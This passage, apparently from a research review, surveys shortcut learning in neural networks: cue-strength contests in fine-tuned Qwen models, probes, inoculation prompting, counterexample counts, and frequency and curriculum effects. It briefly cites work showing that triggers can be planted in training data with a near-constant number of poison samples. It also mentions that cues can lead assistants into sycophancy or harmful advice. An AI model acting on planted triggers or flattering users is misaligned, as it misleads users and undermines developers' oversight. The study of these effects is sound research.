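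When a review's sentiment conflicted with its final punctuation mark, davinci followed sentiment in 98.3% of cases and text-davinci-002 in 99.1%. Most measures of simplicity based on the text alone would rate punctuation as the simpler cue, because it is a single character, while sentiment depends on the meaning of many words.

The researchers then made 8 of the 16 examples in the prompt counterexamples to sentiment, meaning that sentiment gave the wrong label. The other cue gave the right label for all 16. The table shows how often the models followed the other cue.

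| Cue competing with sentiment | Davinci: no counterexamples | Davinci: 8 of 16 | Text-davinci-002: no counterexamples | Text-davinci-002: 8 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final punctuation mark | 1.7% | 26.9% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Length | 1.6% | 64.8% | 1.4% | 23.9% |
| Words in capitals | 8.0% | 56.5% | 1.6% | 43.8% |
| Film or restaurant review | 43.9% | 99.7% | 7.6% | 99.3% |

With the same rate of counterexamples, both models switched almost completely to using the subject of the review as their cue, but text-davinci-002 still followed sentiment in 98% of conflicts with punctuation, even though sentiment predicted the label no better than chance in the prompt. Explanations after each example, stating which punctuation mark the review ended with, worked better than counterexamples and raised the use of punctuation to 49.5%.

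These results agree with Lovering and colleagues that a model's prior preferences determine how much evidence it needs, but the researchers did not measure extractability. The models may also have recognised a task they already knew rather than learned a rule from 16 examples. The researchers suggest that prompting works partly this way, and classifying reviews by sentiment is a very familiar task. The models would then favour sentiment over punctuation, however easy punctuation is to detect, because few pre-training texts label reviews by punctuation.

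Training after pre-training can change these preferences too. In deciding whether one sentence implies another, davinci followed word overlap in 69.5% of cases where the cues conflicted, while text-davinci-002 did so in 39.2%. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning had included similar tasks. The two models also differed in their pre-training data, so instruction tuning may not explain the whole difference.

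### Fine-tuning data or pre-trained model

Without counterexamples, all 20 grammar data sets have the same cell counts, yet the models followed the rule of grammar in some and the shortcut in others, so the difference must come from the cues themselves and from what the model can already do with them. When there are counterexamples, their number matters a great deal, but how many are enough depends on the pre-trained model. In one task, 10 in 10,000 were enough for RoBERTa-base, while GPT-2 needed half the training set when the intended cue was parity.

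A pre-trained model's preferences also come largely from data, in this case its pre-training text. In principle, a forecaster could try to predict the preferences from that text, but none of these studies does. They measure the pre-trained model itself, so their forecasts are of the second type described at the start, which use the data plus a measurement of the network.

BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019, and OpenAI has long since replaced the two versions of GPT-3 tested here. Models with more pre-training needed fewer separating sentences to adopt a grammatical cue, and current models have been pre-trained on far more than 30 billion words. They may still need counterexamples, because pre-training may also make shortcuts easier to learn, and what matters is the difference in how easily the two cues are learned.

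More recent work uses tasks closer to the way developers now train models. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) plants shortcuts in data for answering questions about a document, solving mathematical problems and following instructions with constraints. In the document task, correct answers are more likely to contain a year, although the year doesn't affect whether an answer is right. The experiments compare data sets in which 10% or 90% of the examples carry the shortcut. They therefore vary how often the shortcut appears in the training data, which is one part of Lovering and colleagues' prediction, but testing the whole prediction would also require measuring how easily the model learns each cue.

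Measuring extractability probably requires training the model's own weights. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* compares the feature strengths of cues for probes of a fixed model with those for fine-tuned models, and finds only a weak correlation. This suggests that probing a fixed model, though it takes less compute, would be a poor guide to what the same model learns in fine-tuning. The finding does not contradict Lovering and colleagues, who let all the weights change when they measured extractability.

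## Contests between 37 text cues in fine-tuned language models

Lovering and colleagues predicted a model's choice from the number of bits each cue took to learn. The 2026 study that compared probes with fine-tuned models instead predicted it from the results of other contests. That study matched 37 text cues against one another and fitted a strength to each. The example of the engineer's Spanish code and English prose comes from the same study.

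A human designed the experiments and wrote the report, while AI models did most of the execution using an automated scaffold (software that lets them carry out research tasks) developed at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The study has had no peer review, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. Its author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct. The author worries most about the passages, which AI models wrote and a human only spot-checked.

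### From contests to strengths

Each cue has two values. A short program can insert some cues, such as a single use of the word "walnut" or leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits (4 for a, 3 for e). Others concern style, such as whether the text is in Spanish or English, or whether it sounds confident or hedged. The hardest to define concern content, such as whether a passage makes a false claim or whether a reply goes along with a user's mistake (sycophancy).

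The 37 cues form 666 pairs, and the researchers could fill all four cells of the grid for 663 of them. They trained on each pair in both directions, which makes 1,326 contests. For example, one training set might contain confident happy passages and hedged sad ones, and its counterpart confident sad passages and hedged happy ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the two cues in each one separately. Both classes drew on the same topics, so the subject of a passage did not predict its label.

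Most of the contests used Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning changed all its weights so that it would answer X or Y after reading a passage. The researchers also trained two kinds of linear probe on the internal activity of the unchanged model. One kind used the average activity over the whole passage, and the other used only the activity at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

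They measured the outcome in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of one answer against the other. The unit is the nat, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In a contest between emotional tone and lying, the fine-tuned model favoured the answer "emotional" by 10.4 nats for an emotional, truthful passage. It favoured "not emotional" by 5.6 nats for a flat passage in which every sentence was false, such as one saying that ocean tides come from clockwork engines under the Atlantic, so both answers followed tone. The margin of a contest is the average over the two conflict cells. If all the passages gave these figures, tone would win by 8 nats.

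The fitted model has one number s for each cue:

margin of A over B ≈ s(A) − s(B)

Suppose cue A has a strength of 12 and cue B a strength of 4. The predicted margin is 8 nats, or odds of about 3,000 to 1 in favour of A's answer. A third cue with a strength of 9 should lose to A by 3 nats (20 to 1) and beat B by 5 (about 150 to 1). Adding a constant to every strength leaves the predicted margins unchanged, so the formula has only 36 free numbers to account for 663 pairs. It can do so only if the margins nearly add up, as 3 and 5 add up to 8 in this example.

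Averaging over two cells can hide a disagreement between them. A model that followed tone by 10 nats in one cell and lying by 4 nats in the other would have an average margin of 3 nats for tone. This was rarely a serious problem, because the median gap between the two cells was 1.3 nats, while decisive contests had margins of 5 to 20 nats. The researchers could not predict which cell would have the larger preference.

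### Predicting contests that were left out

To test the strengths, the researchers left out one pair of cues at a time, fitted the strengths to the other pairs and predicted the missing result. Across the 663 pairs, they predicted the right winner 92.4% of the time under fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. The results were also highly transitive. When A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C 98.4% of the time under fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes, compared with 50% if the third result were random.

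This test is easier than predicting the behaviour of a new cue, because both cues in the missing pair still appear in dozens of other contests.

The ranking largely survived changes of model and format. The table compares each variation with the original results.

| Variation | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Probes on four other models (7 to 32 billion parameters) | rank correlation 0.98–0.99 |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B | 0.92 |
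| Fine-tuning OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuning with the question in a chat format | same winner in 91 of 100 pairs |
| Labelled examples in the prompt, without training | about 0.63 with the fine-tuning results |

OLMo and Llama come from other developers and were trained on different text, so the ranking is not peculiar to the Qwen models. However, the fine-tuning figures have wide uncertainty, and the last row comes from only 32 pairs and a model that could barely learn from examples in its prompt.

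Some developers train models on preferences, showing them which of two responses is better. A shortcut in such data is a property that the preferred responses have and the rejected ones lack. The researchers tested one preference method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), on an earlier list of 21 cues. They trained models to write differently for the two classes, such as cheerfully for one and gloomily for the other, then tested which cue triggered each kind of writing.

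Models trained with DPO followed the label classifier's pick about 90% of the time, as did models trained on example responses. The rate was about 92% for refusing a request, 80% for acting cautiously, and 78% for disclosing information. A reward model, which scores responses for use in training, also followed the ranking when the better answers shared a style. But the comparison with DPO used only pairs of cues with very different strengths, so it provides little evidence about close contests, where changing the training method would be most likely to change the winner.

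### Strong cues and weak cues

Leetspeak and the language a passage is written in were among the strongest cues, and both show in nearly every word. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and a writer's mention of being an AI were among the weakest. This is a problem for anyone who wants a classifier to detect such behaviour. If the lying examples in the training set also happen to be more emotional than the honest ones, the classifier will probably detect emotion instead of lying.

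Making the losing cue more blatant helped it only a little. The researchers rewrote the passages so that, for example, a lying passage, which needed only one false claim to qualify, had one in every sentence. This moved the fine-tuned models toward the losing cue by 3.7 nats on average. In close contests the shift was 6.7 nats and reversed the result 58% of the time. In contests between widely separated cues it was only 2.2 nats, too little to matter. The rewrites barely affected probes, shifting them by 0.22 nats on average and reversing one of 663 contests.

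A larger model relied more on content. When Qwen3.6-27B was fine-tuned on the same passages, all the safety-related cues were stronger than in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Harmful advice gained a good deal and the others less, but most of these cues still ranked low. Size may not be the only reason, since Qwen3.6 is also a later generation of the model, and Warstadt and colleagues found that more pre-training can shift preferences too.

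### What strength depends on

The researchers explain the probe results by how much each cue changes the model's average internal activity. They measured this activation difference with the other cue balanced so that its effect cancelled out. It closely matched the probe strengths, even for odd cues such as random strings of characters.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose the average activity is a baseline b, plus or minus a vector u for language, plus or minus a vector v for code. The Spanish code then lies at b + u + v and the English prose at b − u − v. A simple probe points from one class average to the other, in the direction u + v. Spanish prose lies at b + u − v, so its score relative to the baseline is proportional to

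(u + v)·(u − v) = |u|² − |v|².

The probe follows whichever cue has the longer vector, and its margin is the difference between two numbers, one for each cue. To the extent that cues add up in this way, a formula based on strengths should fit probes well. As in the two-cue regression, a cue's influence grows with the square of its size, so cues spread over the whole text have a large advantage. If a planted word changed the activity only at its own token in a 100-token passage, its vector would be a hundredth as long as the vector for an equally large change at every token, and its strength would be 10,000 times smaller. In a real model, later tokens can also carry traces of the word.

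This account fit fine-tuned models far less well. Planted marks were much stronger in these models than the marks' effect on average activity suggested. The researchers think a fine-tuned model may learn to attend to a mark in one place, but they could not establish the cause. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63, which the researchers call weak, but it is high enough for a passage-averaged probe to give a rough idea of the order.

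The activation difference was much more informative when measured at the decision token, where the model is about to answer. Its rank correlation with the fine-tuning strengths was 0.85. Decision-token probes on three other models also recovered the Qwen3-1.7B fine-tuning order, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.89. Measurements on a fixed model can thus be a fairly good guide to fine-tuning if they are taken at the right token.

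Mehri and Schütze (2026) found similar evidence in work on factual knowledge, *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They taught eleven language models invented facts that followed the pattern of real ones. For example, a model might learn that Paris has the label "crab", as all European places do, while Asian places have the label "zebra", and then be asked for the label of Munich. Before fine-tuning, they tested how well a linear probe could read the continent from the model's activity at the place name. Across 70 such relations, the probe's accuracy correlated with success on new names at 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts, how common the names were in pre-training text, and the number of answers and training examples. These tasks had no planted shortcut,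 so they show what a model can build on in fine-tuning, which is only part of predicting its choice between two usable cues.

A cue's strength also depended on the layer. In Qwen3-1.7B, the language of a passage was a strong cue in the early layers and strongest near the end, but much weaker in between. Whether a passage argued for a thesis was a weak cue in the early and late layers but ranked near the top in the middle ones. The researchers suggest that the middle layers represent more abstract properties. Lying and sycophancy ranked near the bottom throughout, so choosing a different layer would not have made them strong cues for a probe.

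Passage length barely predicted which cue won, scoring 0.53 where guessing scores 0.50, and topic and paragraph layout did no better than guessing. A predictor based on word counts scored about 0.67, which the researchers attribute to pairs of values that use different vocabularies, as Spanish and English do. This difference in vocabulary may not be just a flaw in the test. It may partly explain why language is a strong cue, because a cue that changes most of the words gives the model evidence at almost every token.

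The study did not measure simplicity, so it cannot show that the stronger cue is the simpler one. Different measures of simplicity would rank some of the 37 cues differently. Checking for the word "walnut" takes a very short program, but the rule is sensitive on passages that contain the word, because deleting it changes the answer. Leetspeak also has a short rule, but no change to a single word can remove it. The existing passages would also be enough to measure extractability, since every grid has examples that differ in only one cue. Comparing the bits needed for each cue with its fitted strength would test whether Lovering and colleagues' measurements predict the order of cue strength.

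### Where a single ranking fails

For a few pairs of cues, reversing the correlation between them changed which one the model learned, which could not happen if each cue had one fixed strength. A model fine-tuned on confident happy passages and hedged sad ones learned mood, but a model fine-tuned on confident sad passages and hedged happy ones learned confidence. Sycophancy and hedging were another pair that switched. The researchers found that the cues in these pairs tended to overlap in the model's internal activity, but other overlapping pairs did not switch, and the researchers cannot fully explain why.

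Probes almost never behaved this way. In the calculation above, reversing the correlation changes the probe's direction to u − v and the conflict input to b + u + v, but the result is still |u|² − |v|² because the overlap between u and v cancels in both cases. Fine-tuned models do sometimes switch, so they must be doing something other than adding two fixed contributions.

Contests between cues of similar strength were unreliable for a different reason. In about 40% of fine-tuning runs, the model gave nearly every passage the same label. These models had failed to learn the training task, in which each label applied to half the passages and either cue was enough to predict it. Other runs learned one of the cues, but repeating the training on the same data sometimes led the model to learn the other.

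The margin may exaggerate the link between ties and collapse. A model that always answers X favours one cue in the first conflict cell and the other cue, by about the same amount, in the second, so its margin is close to zero however unequal the cues are. Unlike the margin, each run's accuracy would distinguish a true tie from a failed run.

The rankings also come from contests between two cues, and real data may contain many. When the researchers extended the design to six correlated cues, the probes and fine-tuned models no longer fully agreed, and how they differed depended on the layer the probe used. Cue strengths fitted to pairs do not apply directly to such contests.

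### Changing which cue the model learns

The simplest remedy is to name the intended cue in the prompt. To favour numbers, for example, the researchers told the model to classify each passage by how many specific figures it used and to ignore everything else. Compared with a neutral prompt of the same form, this moved fine-tuned models toward the named cue in the large majority of the 1,326 cases (each pair, with each cue named in turn). Models usually moved toward the named cue when it had been losing, too, although such a shift may not be enough to make it win. Models relied less on some of the strongest cues, including leetspeak, when the prompt named them. At 27 billion parameters, naming the cue worked well even for lying.

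Probes averaged over the passage barely changed, although the instruction came before the passage and could have affected how the model processed it. Naming a cue seems to change the model's answer while leaving its representation of the text much the same.

Other experiments found that naming a property in training can make a model learn it less. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for the test, the model answered in English, often still in capitals. Spanish and capitals were properties of the model's own output here rather than cues for a label.

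A test with a true shortcut gave a similar result. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all other reviews had lower ratings. They reversed this pattern in the test, so a model that used the shortcut would do badly. Telling the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambiance made it rely on ambiance less, and the best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Instructions that named an unrelated concept, such as shoe size, worked much worse.

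The results are compatible if the effect depends on whether the instruction is still there at test time. Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction makes the named behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general habits less. Much of the behaviour then disappears when the instruction is removed. In the feature-strength study, the instruction defined the classification task and seems to have remained in the prompt for the test. The engineer could therefore name code as the intended cue, but she should keep the instruction in use after training, because removing it might weaken the cue she wanted.

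The researchers added counterexamples to the training set. These were passages from the two conflict cells, labelled according to the weaker cue. For both fine-tuning and probes, their effect depended on their number rather than their share of the training set. Lovering and colleagues reported counterexample rates, but each of their experiments used a data set of fixed size, so number and share rose together.

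Description length may explain this. The table shows how many extra bits a model uses when it relies on the shortcut alone, assuming the counterexamples are split equally between the two conflict cells.

| Training examples | Counterexamples | Share | Bits wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 286 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 454 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 2,864 |

Ten times as much data raises the waste by only about 60% if the number of counterexamples stays at 50, but tenfold if their share stays at 5%. The pressure to give up the shortcut thus depends mainly on the number of counterexamples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a similar rule for triggers planted in training data.

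Sometimes only one kind of counterexample is available. The engineer, for example, may find Spanish prose but no English code, as in her second data set. The researchers tested this case for all 663 pairs by training on three cells, with the third labelled according to the weaker cue, and testing on the fourth. Adding the third cell moved nearly every model toward the intended cue, typically by 10 to 20 nats, and the models classified the fourth cell correctly in 69% of cases.

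The method failed systematically when the original gap in strength exceeded about 12.7 nats. Most of the failures involved lying and other safety-related behaviour. The outcome also depended on the shortcut, and a third cell had almost no effect against cues that transform the whole text, such as leetspeak. A rule that requires both cues still fits all three cells.

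## How often and how early a cue appears

In the contests between 37 text cues, both values of each cue appeared equally often in the training passages, so no cue could have an advantage from being more common. In ordinary training data, some cues appear in almost every document and others in one in a million, and a cue may first appear early in training or only near the end. These differences could affect which cue a network learns, but their effects are hard to isolate because common cues also tend to be simple or reliable.

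### Simple statistics first

Networks tend to learn simple statistics of their data, such as class averages or the frequencies of word pairs, before complex ones. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) measured this order by training networks on real photographs and testing them throughout training on altered ones.

In one test, researchers made the smallest changes to the pixel values of one class, such as aeroplanes, that would match their averages and pairwise correlations to those of another class, such as birds. A network that relied only on these statistics would then answer "bird". After 1,024 of 65,536 training steps, a convolutional network assigned more than 40% of the altered images to the new class, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. By the end of training, the networks were much less sensitive to the change.

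Another test used artificial images that matched the simple statistics of a class but were otherwise random. Those based on small colour photographs look nothing like aeroplanes or birds. Some of the artificial images matched only the distribution of values at each pixel. Early in training, on some data sets, some networks classified these images more accurately than they classified real photographs. The networks' accuracy on these images also fell later in training, often to below chance.

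For text, Belrose and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models that have 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were published at many stages of training. They generated one set of sequences by drawing each token according to its overall frequency, and another by drawing each token according to the one before it. Loss on both sets reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for the first set, and then rose until about step 1,000. It later fell again, apparently because the models had learned to infer a sequence's pattern from its earlier tokens. In the smaller models, loss eventually rose a second time.

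A network can therefore learn a cue first and later stop following it. The photographs are better evidence for this than the text, because the aeroplanes with the statistics of birds put simple and complex cues in conflict. The generated sequences contain no complex cues, so a model that still used pairs of tokens but also relied on sentence structure could do badly on them.

In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) extended the test to longer combinations of words. An interaction among three words is a pattern that relations between pairs of words cannot reproduce. To control how many words could interact, they built transformers with simplified attention, in which n layers can capture interactions among at most 2^(n−1) + 1 words. The limit is 3 words with two layers, 9 with four and 33 with six.

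They trained these models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and then used each model to rewrite test stories word by word. One story rewritten by the two-layer model includes the words "He was very hungry lion the with not could play". They then trained an ordinary BERT-style transformer on the original stories and measured its loss on the rewritten ones.

| Longest interaction in the rewritten stories | When the transformer stopped improving on them |
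|---|---|
| 3 words | after about 10,000 steps |
| 9 words | after about 30,000 steps |
| 33 words | still improving at 100,000 steps |

A small GPT-style model learned in the same order. Rende and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may have left traces of the original stories, so the limits of 3, 9 and 33 words are probably not exact.

These experiments establish the order in which networks learn patterns, but not whether simplicity or frequency causes it. A short pattern is simpler than any longer pattern that contains it, and it also occurs at least as often. For example, "old lion" occurs at least as often as "the old lion". A network that learned strictly by frequency, with no preference for simplicity, would therefore still tend to learn short patterns first. Spectral bias also predicts an order of learning, but that order depends on how fast a function varies, not on how often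 a pattern occurs.

### Answering from the prompt or from memory

To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change the frequencies. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) did this in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* for two ways of answering a question. A transformer can find the answer in its prompt or recall one it stored in its weights during training.

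The training data came from Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Every sequence had eight drawings, each followed by its character's number, and then a final drawing whose number the transformer had to predict. Each character kept the same number throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the final character appeared three times among the first eight drawings, so the transformer could either copy the number from the sequence or recall it from training. A second character also appeared three times, which prevented the transformer from picking the most common number. In the other sequences, the drawings were random.

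The researchers tested whether the network used the prompt by showing it new characters with randomly assigned numbers, which it could not have memorized. They tested its memory by showing it familiar characters whose numbers were not in the prompt. They then changed one property of the training data at a time.

| Change in the training data | Accuracy from the prompt | Accuracy from memory |
|---|---|---|
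| More bursty sequences | rose | fell |
| More characters (100 to 12,800, using rotated and mirrored copies) | rose | fell |
| More variation between drawings of a character | tended to rise | fell |
| More possible numbers for each character | rose | no figure given |
| More unequal character frequencies | fell | rose for the ten most common characters, stayed at chance for rare ones |

Only some of these changes isolate frequency. Changing the share of bursty sequences also changes how predictive copying is. With 1,600 characters, the prompt of a random sequence contains the final character only about 0.5% of the time, so the share of sequences that copying can solve nearly equals the share that are bursty. Giving a character several possible numbers makes memory less predictive, because its number changes from one sequence to the next.

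Adding characters makes each one rarer, but it also makes the memory rule more complex, while the copying rule stays the same length. Just listing which number belongs to which character takes about 525 bits for 100 characters, 14,700 for 1,600 and 156,000 for 12,800. Chan and colleagues found that transformers with 1,600 characters memorised them much more slowly, even when compared at the same number of exposures per character. The length of the list might explain that delay, but the rarity of each character cannot.

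In most of these experiments, 90% of the sequences were bursty, so copying could solve about 90% of the training sequences, while memory could solve all of them. Transformers trained on many characters still learned to copy. Here too, the networks learned the simpler cue although it was less predictive, as the description-length account would predict when there are too few examples to justify the longer rule.

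Unequal frequencies provide the cleanest evidence of frequency's effect, because remembering a common character's number takes about as many bits as remembering a rare one's. The researchers made the r-th most common character appear in proportion to 1/r^a, where a larger exponent a means more inequality. With a = 1 and 1,600 characters, the most common character makes up 12.6% of appearances and the rarest 0.008%. At this exponent, which is close to that of word frequencies in many languages, a single transformer remembered the common characters and could still use the prompt for new ones. One network can thus rely on different cues for different inputs, and here frequency determined which characters it remembered.

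Frequencies have this effect only in some architectures. Recurrent networks with the same number of parameters did not learn to use the prompt from the same data. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* reproduces the effects of burstiness, number of classes and unequal frequencies in a minimal attention-only network. *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026) describes a similar transition in a one-layer transformer built as an electronic circuit, where training on 10 classes favoured memorisation and training on 100 favoured use of the prompt.

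The preference can also change during training. Some of Chan and colleagues' transformers used the prompt at first and later relied more on memory. *Contrast Matters* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Singh and colleagues with the same finding. In *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), a transformer that saw only 16 labelling schemes first worked out the scheme from its prompt, then gradually switched to memorised answers. Memorising 16 schemes takes time, but they keep recurring in the data, so the model can eventually rely on memory instead.

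*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that transformers ended up using stored associations only when the correct label was somewhere in the prompt, rather than relying on memory alone. With 1,600 characters and 5 drawings of each, they never learned to use the prompt for new characters. With 12,800 characters and 5 drawings of each, they gained this ability, lost it and later regained it, so even a long run may not reveal the final strategy.

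### Equal frequency, unequal difficulty

The order in which a network learns patterns depends on more than how often each one appears, as Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) show in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*. Their analysis assumes that a network learns a context, meaning the text before a token, at a rate proportional to how often the context appears. But the rate also depends on the context's ambiguity, which is the number of tokens that could plausibly come next.

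In their toy model, only the last layer of the network learns. The vocabulary has d tokens, and k of them are equally likely to follow a given context. Late in training, the excess loss from imperfect predictions is approximately

k(d − k) / (t × d),

where t is training time. If k is much smaller than d, this is about k/t. Under the assumption about frequency, t is proportional to the number of appearances, so a context with ten possible continuations must appear about ten times as often as a context with one to reach the same excess loss. In practice the handicap is larger, because each appearance shows only one of the ten continuations. This adds noise to the updates, whereas a context with a single continuation adds none.

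The researchers tested the prediction on a transformer with 4 million parameters, using artificial text in which each word depended only on the two before it. They took the probabilities from TinyStories, so they knew how often each pair of words appeared and what should follow it. Among equally common pairs, the transformer made larger errors on the more ambiguous ones, mostly by giving some probability to words that never followed them. A simple formula based on frequency and ambiguity fitted the errors well. The toy model also predicts a slow start for ambiguous contexts, but this did not appear, perhaps because even the shortest training run had already passed that phase.

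Nobody knows the true probabilities for natural text, so Zucchet and colleagues substituted the predictions of OLMo-2 13B, an open language model, and compared the 1-billion-parameter version with it. Because almost every long context is unique, they estimated how common a context was by counting other contexts that produced similar internal activity in the larger model. Among contexts with the same estimated frequency, the smaller model again differed more from the larger one on those that were ambiguous. This is weaker evidence than the artificial text provides, since the frequencies and the substitute probabilities both came from the same imperfect model.

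Contrary to the pattern, the two models agreed closely on some rare contexts. In these cases, the models could copy from earlier in the text. A model that has learned to copy can continue a repeated name that it never saw in training. Zucchet and colleagues accept that structure shared between contexts undermines their assumption about frequency, because it lets a model predict rare contexts accurately with a mechanism it learned from other contexts. They suggest that shared mechanisms matter most for ambiguous contexts, because memorising these is slow enough for the mechanisms to develop.

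How often a cue appears depends on what one counts. The sentence "my walrus who doesn't sing does move" may appear only once in a data set, while thousands of others share its structure, with a clause between the subject and its verb. A forecast based on counts of phrases would leave out the evidence from sentence structure, which determined the rule that transformers learned from Qin and colleagues' sentence mixtures.

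### Changing the order of the examples

Two data sets can have the same counts but present their examples in a different order. *Position* points out that examples later in training have more influence on the final model. However, early examples might determine which cues are available to the network when it sees the later examples.

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied how reliable a shortcut was in the first stage of training. They laid a texture over every image in a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, so the texture's prevalence stayed at 100% and only its predictivity varied. In the second stage, the texture was a highly reliable guide to the object. The table gives averages for two convolutional networks on images where object and texture conflicted.

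| Share of textures matching the object in stage one | Correct object: before stage two | Correct object: after one pass of stage two | Followed texture: before stage two | Followed texture: after one pass of stage two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 4.7% | 6.8% | 82.7% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 55.8% | 98.1% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 74.7% | 99.4% |

Making the texture unreliable in the first stage kept the networks from following it only until the second stage began. After 48 passes, all the networks followed the texture every time. Degrading the images in the first stage did not help either if the texture still gave the right answer.

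The protection lasted longer in a similar experiment with handwritten digits. After a first stage in which the texture matched the digit 25% of the time, a small convolutional network still classified 63.3% of conflict images by digit after one pass of biased training. When the texture had always matched in the first stage, the figure was 3.2%. This is possibly because digits are easier to recognise than objects in photographs, so gradient starvation could hinder the network's learning of the texture in the second stage, but Park and colleagues did not test this explanation.

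In another experiment, classifiers trained on the fixed outputs of existing image networks relied more on the texture when it predicted the label more reliably. Because those networks were already trained, this experiment measures the effect of predictivity and not of timing.

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the total number of exposures to each example equal and changed only the order. They asked 207 people to classify drawings of bugs as "good" or "bad". There were eight different bugs, built from three features with two values each. One feature gave the right answer for six bugs, and the other two bugs were exceptions. A learner could follow this simple rule and be right 75% of the time, or also learn the exceptions and always be right.

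Each participant completed 240 trials in five blocks. The share of exceptions rose from 0 to 50% across the blocks for one group, fell from 50% to 0 for another, and stayed at 25% for the third. The researchers also trained a small network on each person's exact sequence of trials, and classified the strategy that each person and each network used in the final test.

| Order of exceptions | People: rule with exceptions | People: rule only | Networks: rule with exceptions | Networks: rule only |
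|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 65.3% | 22.2% | 51.4% | 19.4% |
| Constant | 44.4% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Decreasing | 19.4% | 56.9% | 29.2% | 58.3% |

Overall predictivity, prevalence and complexity were the same in all three conditions, so only the order can explain the differences. But order could matter merely because learners remember the last block best, so Rubruck and colleagues retrained the networks with an extra block of 48 trials, a quarter of them exceptions, at the end of every sequence. The disadvantage of the decreasing order disappeared, and the advantage of the increasing order on exceptions shrank from 6.3 percentage points to 4.0. The most recent examples therefore account for all of the disadvantage and about a third of the advantage.

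The researchers attribute the remaining benefit to the network's internal representation. If a network learns the simple rule first, it represents the bugs mainly by one feature and has to recover the other two before it can learn the exceptions. They argue that increasing the exceptions gradually helps the network recover those features. If so, it should help more when a learner has more to recover.

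In a second experiment, networks first learned a different task that required either one feature or a combination of two. The increasing order then improved their accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 points after the one-feature task and by 1.8 points after the two-feature task. In a study of 1,027 people, the benefit was also larger after the one-feature task. When the researchers froze the networks' hidden layer so that the first task could not change the representation, the benefit was about 11 points after either task.

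The researchers gave these networks only 32 hidden units and added noise to their activity, partly because theory predicts that curricula have an effect under those conditions. They also chose the learning rate and noise level so that the networks' accuracy would match that of the human participants. The networks' resemblance to people is therefore partly a result of these choices, although the benefit for exceptions appeared in 34 of the 35 settings they tried. Rubruck and colleagues note that curricula do not reliably improve performance in ordinary deep networks.

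The two studies appear to support opposite ways of starting training, but they differed in how training ended. Park and colleagues found that networks relied less on a shortcut if it was unreliable at the start, while in the bug experiment the best results came from starting with a rule that was always right. The photograph networks finished on data in which the shortcut was highly reliable, while half of the last block in the increasing order consisted of counterexamples to the simple rule. The engineer could begin with Spanish code and English prose if she ended with enough Spanish prose and English code. In the reverse order, the network might forget what it had learned from the counterexamples.

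### Frequency without reliability or simplicity

How often a cue appears does not alone predict whether a network will rely on it. The engineer's 100 extra passages of Spanish prose made Spanish more common but less reliable as a cue, so a network trained on the new set should be less likely to rely on it.

If a cue appears only with one label, making it more common also makes it more predictive. The word that appeared in 2% of passages, all of them code, had a predictivity of only 52%. If it appeared in 40% of passages, still only in code, its predictivity would be 90%. If a network then relied on the word more, the increase would not be an effect of frequency alone.

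Frequency best predicts which cue a network learns when the cues are equally complex and equally reliable, like the numbers of two Omniglot characters. The network is then more likely to remember the more common one. When cues differ in complexity, the experimenter would have to make the complex cue more frequent to separate the effects of frequency and simplicity, because in natural data the simple cue is usually also the more frequent one.

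## Cues that govern learned behaviour in agents and assistants

An agent that follows a shortcut may take many competent steps toward the wrong result, rather than just giving a wrong label as a classifier does. Cues can also determine whether an assistant searches the web, adopts a user's opinion or gives harmful advice. Some findings about labels also apply here, since models trained to write in different styles mostly responded to the same cues as the label classifiers in the 37-cue study. But training with rewards often scores only the final result, so a needless action that a cue triggers may not lower the model's score.

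### The coin at the end of the level

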